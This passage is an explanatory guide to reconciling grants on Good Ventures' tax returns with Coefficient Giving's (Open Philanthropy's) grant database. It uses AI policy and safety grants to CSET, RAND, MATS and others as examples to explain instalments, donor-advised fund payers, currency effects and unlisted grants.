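Three awards to CSET could explain the payment. Open Philanthropy dates the launch grant of $55 million over five years to January 2019. A later grant added $8 million, apparently in January 2021. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* describes the third award, $38.92 million over three years, as general support.

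The first and third awards both cover the year to June 2023. Equal annual instalments would be $11.0 million and about $13.0 million, or about $24.0 million together. None of these matches the $17.89 million line, which is probably an unequal instalment of one award or parts of both.

To test this, a reader could add up Good Ventures' payments for CSET on every return since the year ending June 2019 and compare the sum with the awards' total of $101.92 million. The sum should exclude the $1.18 million that the 2023 return lists for a CSET project on risky biotechnology research, because that money was for a separate purpose.

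CSET, the recipient, reported its third round of funding as $42 million, which is $3.08 million more than the database lists. CSET may have counted another grant from around the same time, so it is worth looking for a second entry of about $3 million.

According to Open Philanthropy, the $5.5 million gift to RAND was for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend as he chose. He used it for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. The return's description of the gift as "general support" is therefore accurate, but it doesn't show that the money was related to AI.

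Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* dates a $10.5 million grant to October 2023, but Good Ventures had paid RAND the same amount by 30 June. RAND may have received two grants of $10.5 million, or the database may give a date later than the decision.

The second explanation is more likely. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* lists five Good Ventures payments for 2024: $5 million, two of $2.5 million, $2 million and $666,667. No single payment or combination of them equals $10.5 million. A second grant would have had to come from another payer or in another year.

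Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* gives the same October date, but it uses the same text as Open Philanthropy's page, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Grantable's list also helps explain the smallest RAND payment, which seems to be part of a $2 million award. The $666,667 listed for 2024 is probably the second of three instalments, so a reader should look for a single $2 million entry.

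The other lines, for Horizon and the Center for AI Safety, have unusual amounts, so an exact match in the funder's database should be easy to recognise. If the database has a larger award instead, the line is probably one instalment of it.

For MIT, the database has a $3.6 million award titled "AI Trends and Impacts Research (2025)". It is too recent to explain the $6.02 million payment, but the year in the title suggests that there is an earlier award for the same work, which would be the one to compare with the payment.

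Redwood's grant needs the most care to match because Good Ventures also paid exactly $3 million to an organisation that appears to be the Arc Institute, which does biomedical research. A search by amount alone could find the wrong grant. A search for Redwood's name could also miss the entry for its office, which may have the office's name in its title instead.

### Why the two disagree

Most mismatches have one of six causes:

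| Cause | Typical sign | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Instalments | The payment is smaller than the award | Add up payments over several returns |
| Another paying entity | The database has an entry, but the expected return has no line | Search the other payers' returns and the recipient's Schedule A |
| Currency | The amounts differ by a few per cent | Find the amount in the original currency |
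| Delayed publication | A recent grant has no entry | Check the database again after a few months |
| Deliberate omission | An old grant has no entry | Look for evidence about the recipient and the subject |
| Error | A date, name or amount conflicts with other records | Compare the entry with the recipient's records |

Coefficient Giving has donor-advised funds at Silicon Valley Community Foundation and National Philanthropic Trust, according to its guidance for recipients. An award in its grant database could therefore be on either sponsor's tax return instead of Good Ventures'.

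Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists a 2024 grant of $7,527,232 from National Philanthropic Trust, with "health" as the purpose. Horizon places technology specialists in government, so the listed purpose is little help in tracing the grant. Coefficient Giving may have recommended it, but the trust has many other donors. An entry for the same amount in Coefficient Giving's grant database would be strong evidence that the recommendation came from Coefficient Giving.

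The page also lists $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund in 2022. A reader who added up only Good Ventures' payments to Horizon would miss this too.

Given the same guidance, some of the $2.5 million that Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid the Center for AI Safety in 2023 and 2024 could have come from Coefficient Giving's account at the community foundation. The payments didn't match the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations, so it is worth searching the database for $1,455,200 and $1,050,540.

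The recipient's tax return can help identify the payer. Coefficient Giving explains that grants from its donor-advised funds count as public support for a US charity, while those from Good Ventures or the Action Fund do not. This distinction affects the amount above the 2% limit on the charity's Schedule A.

Suppose a charity received $10 million over five years, including a $4 million award listed in the database, and had no other large private donors. The limit would be $200,000. Schedule A would show $3.8 million above the limit if Good Ventures paid the award, but nothing above it if National Philanthropic Trust did.

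Coefficient Giving prefers to pay recipients in their local currency. Its database lists the dollar equivalent of one £4,251,555 grant as about $5,423,018, calculated "at the time of conversion". The dollar amount matches that of an award to the University of Oxford for an AI governance initiative.

The exchange rate was about $1.28 to the pound. If the pound had risen by 5% before the payment, the return would show about $271,000 more than the database. A search for the exact dollar amount would fail, even though both records were correct. The pound amount is better to compare with the recipient's records.

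Some database entries lack basic information. One of Open Philanthropy's entries for the University of Texas at Austin has no amount, and another, for $20,000 in prizes at an AI safety competition, has no organisation. A matching program should flag blank fields for someone to check, because treating a blank amount as zero would produce a false mismatch.

### Telling an omission from a delay

The time since payment is the best evidence of whether a missing entry is just late, because Coefficient Giving usually publishes entries within a few months. If a grant on Good Ventures' return for the year to June 2023 still has no entry in October 2026, more than three years after the payment, an ordinary delay is very unlikely to be the reason.

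For newer grants, a reader can also look at:

- Older copies of the database. If an entry appears in a later copy, the funder only delayed it. If an entry disappears, the funder removed or renamed it.
- The recipient's announcements. If the recipient has already publicised the grant, it probably didn't ask for privacy, so a backlog or an error becomes more likely.
- The recipient's work and location. Political work, or work in a country with a repressive government, makes a deliberate omission more plausible.
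- Similar grants. If a whole group of scholarships is missing, the funder may have combined them in one entry.

Comparing filings with a funder's database doesn't prove why a grant is missing. It can also be hard to tell a delayed grant from a withheld one, because Karnofsky described holding back sensitive grants as a delay that could last indefinitely. Unless the funder or recipient explains the omission, "unlisted" is more accurate than "hidden".

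A grant that Good Ventures pays is public even if the database omits it. But if the sponsor of a donor-advised fund pays a foreign group, the grant could be missing from the database and unidentifiable on the sponsor's return.

A reader who finds a grant that is in a tax filing but not in the funder's database should consider the recipient's safety before drawing attention to it. The funder may have had a good reason to omit the grant, and a post about it would attract more notice than a name on a long tax return.

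### From the database to the return

Searching the filings for a grant listed in a funder's database shows whether the announced grant has led to a payment. A reader can use the award date and the length of the grant to work out which years' returns could cover a payment. The reader can then check Good Ventures' returns for those years, followed by those of Coefficient Giving Advisors, the Action Fund and the two sponsors.

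Coefficient Giving recommends grants before the payer has finished its own checks, but it reports that payers have approved over 99% of them. A grant missing from a filing is therefore more likely to be in a different return or year than to have been cancelled.

A large grant to MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, is a useful test. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* reproduces a database entry, dated May 2025, for $23,648,000 over two years, which would be $11,824,000 per payment if paid in two equal instalments. If Good Ventures made the first payment by 30 June 2025, it should be on the return that was due by May 2026. Otherwise, it should be on the next return, which may not be ready until May 2027.

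Other entries from 2025 are harder to match:

- Open Philanthropy lists $775,000 to Berkeley for a research group called the InterACT Lab and $59,400 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for the same lab. A search for only one payee would miss part of the $834,400.
- A $680,000 award for research on AI benchmarks has a person's name in the organisation field. The payee could be that person or a university. The largest scholarship on Good Ventures' 2023 return was only $140,227, so a university is worth checking first.
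- Some entries may not be grants at all. Open Philanthropy describes the database as covering "grants and impact investments". A foundation would report such an investment in Part VIII of Form 990-PF, not in the grant list.

Refunds can also make a database total too high. Coefficient Giving normally requires recipients of project-specific grants to give back unspent money or request an extension. The database may still list the original award, while the refund appears on a later tax return as part of a single total.

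### What a database adds

The database gives reasons for two gifts to RAND, totalling $16 million, that the return describes only as general support. Open Philanthropy wrote that Matheny's earlier work on technology and security had impressed it, and that Luke Muehlhauser, who led its AI governance grantmaking, had recommended both gifts. The entry for the $10.5 million gift also lists a graduate school and a research centre on China among the uses, but doesn't show how much each received.

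This kind of detail may be harder to find for newer grants, because Coefficient Giving stopped writing summaries for most of them in mid-2025. Even the older entries usually don't disclose relationships between the funder and the recipient, so a missing disclosure is not evidence that there was no conflict of interest.

Adding up grants by focus area gives a quick estimate of AI spending, but focus areas don't correspond exactly to the subject of the work. The $10.5 million RAND gift is under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", although part of it went to the China centre. The $23.6 million grant to MATS is under a broader category, "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", and an $885,000 grant to the University of Texas at Austin for AI safety research is under "Global Catastrophic Risks".

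Adding up only the AI category would therefore include some work on other subjects and miss at least $24.5 million for AI safety research and training. It is better to also search the titles and summaries in the other categories.

The database can show a grant well before the payer's return does. Its 2025 entries include $5.4 million to Oxford, $4.1 million to Epoch and $3.0 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. A reader can use these figures to find the payments when the returns come out, but the amounts paid in 2025 may differ.

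The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list can link an individual donor, such as Jaan Tallinn, to a grant that would otherwise show only a sponsor's name. Coefficient Giving's database is less helpful for identifying individual donors because its entries show that the organisation recommended a grant, but not whose money paid for it.

A funder's guidance for recipients can provide details missing from both its grant database and the tax return. For example, Coefficient Giving limits universities' overheads to 10% of direct costs. If this rule applied to the $6.02 million MIT payment, at most about $547,000 of it was for overheads. The rule may have been different when MIT received its award.

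### Comparisons by other people

Third-party sites mostly copy one source each. Grantable uses tax filings, while DataHub and Longterm Wiki use Open Philanthropy's database. These sites can speed up a search, but two that copied the same source don't independently confirm a grant.

Longterm Wiki comes closest to a published comparison, because it labels some records with source-check results. Its MATS record is labeled "Failed source check" and rounds the award to $24 million, while the entry's text gives $23,648,000. The rounding may explain the failed check, but the label doesn't show that the grant is false or unpaid.

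The site also has a table of 2,625 other grants by Coefficient Giving, which is a convenient place to look for the lines that are still unmatched, such as those for Horizon and the Center for AI Safety. Any match then needs checking against the original entry, especially if the table has rounded the amount.
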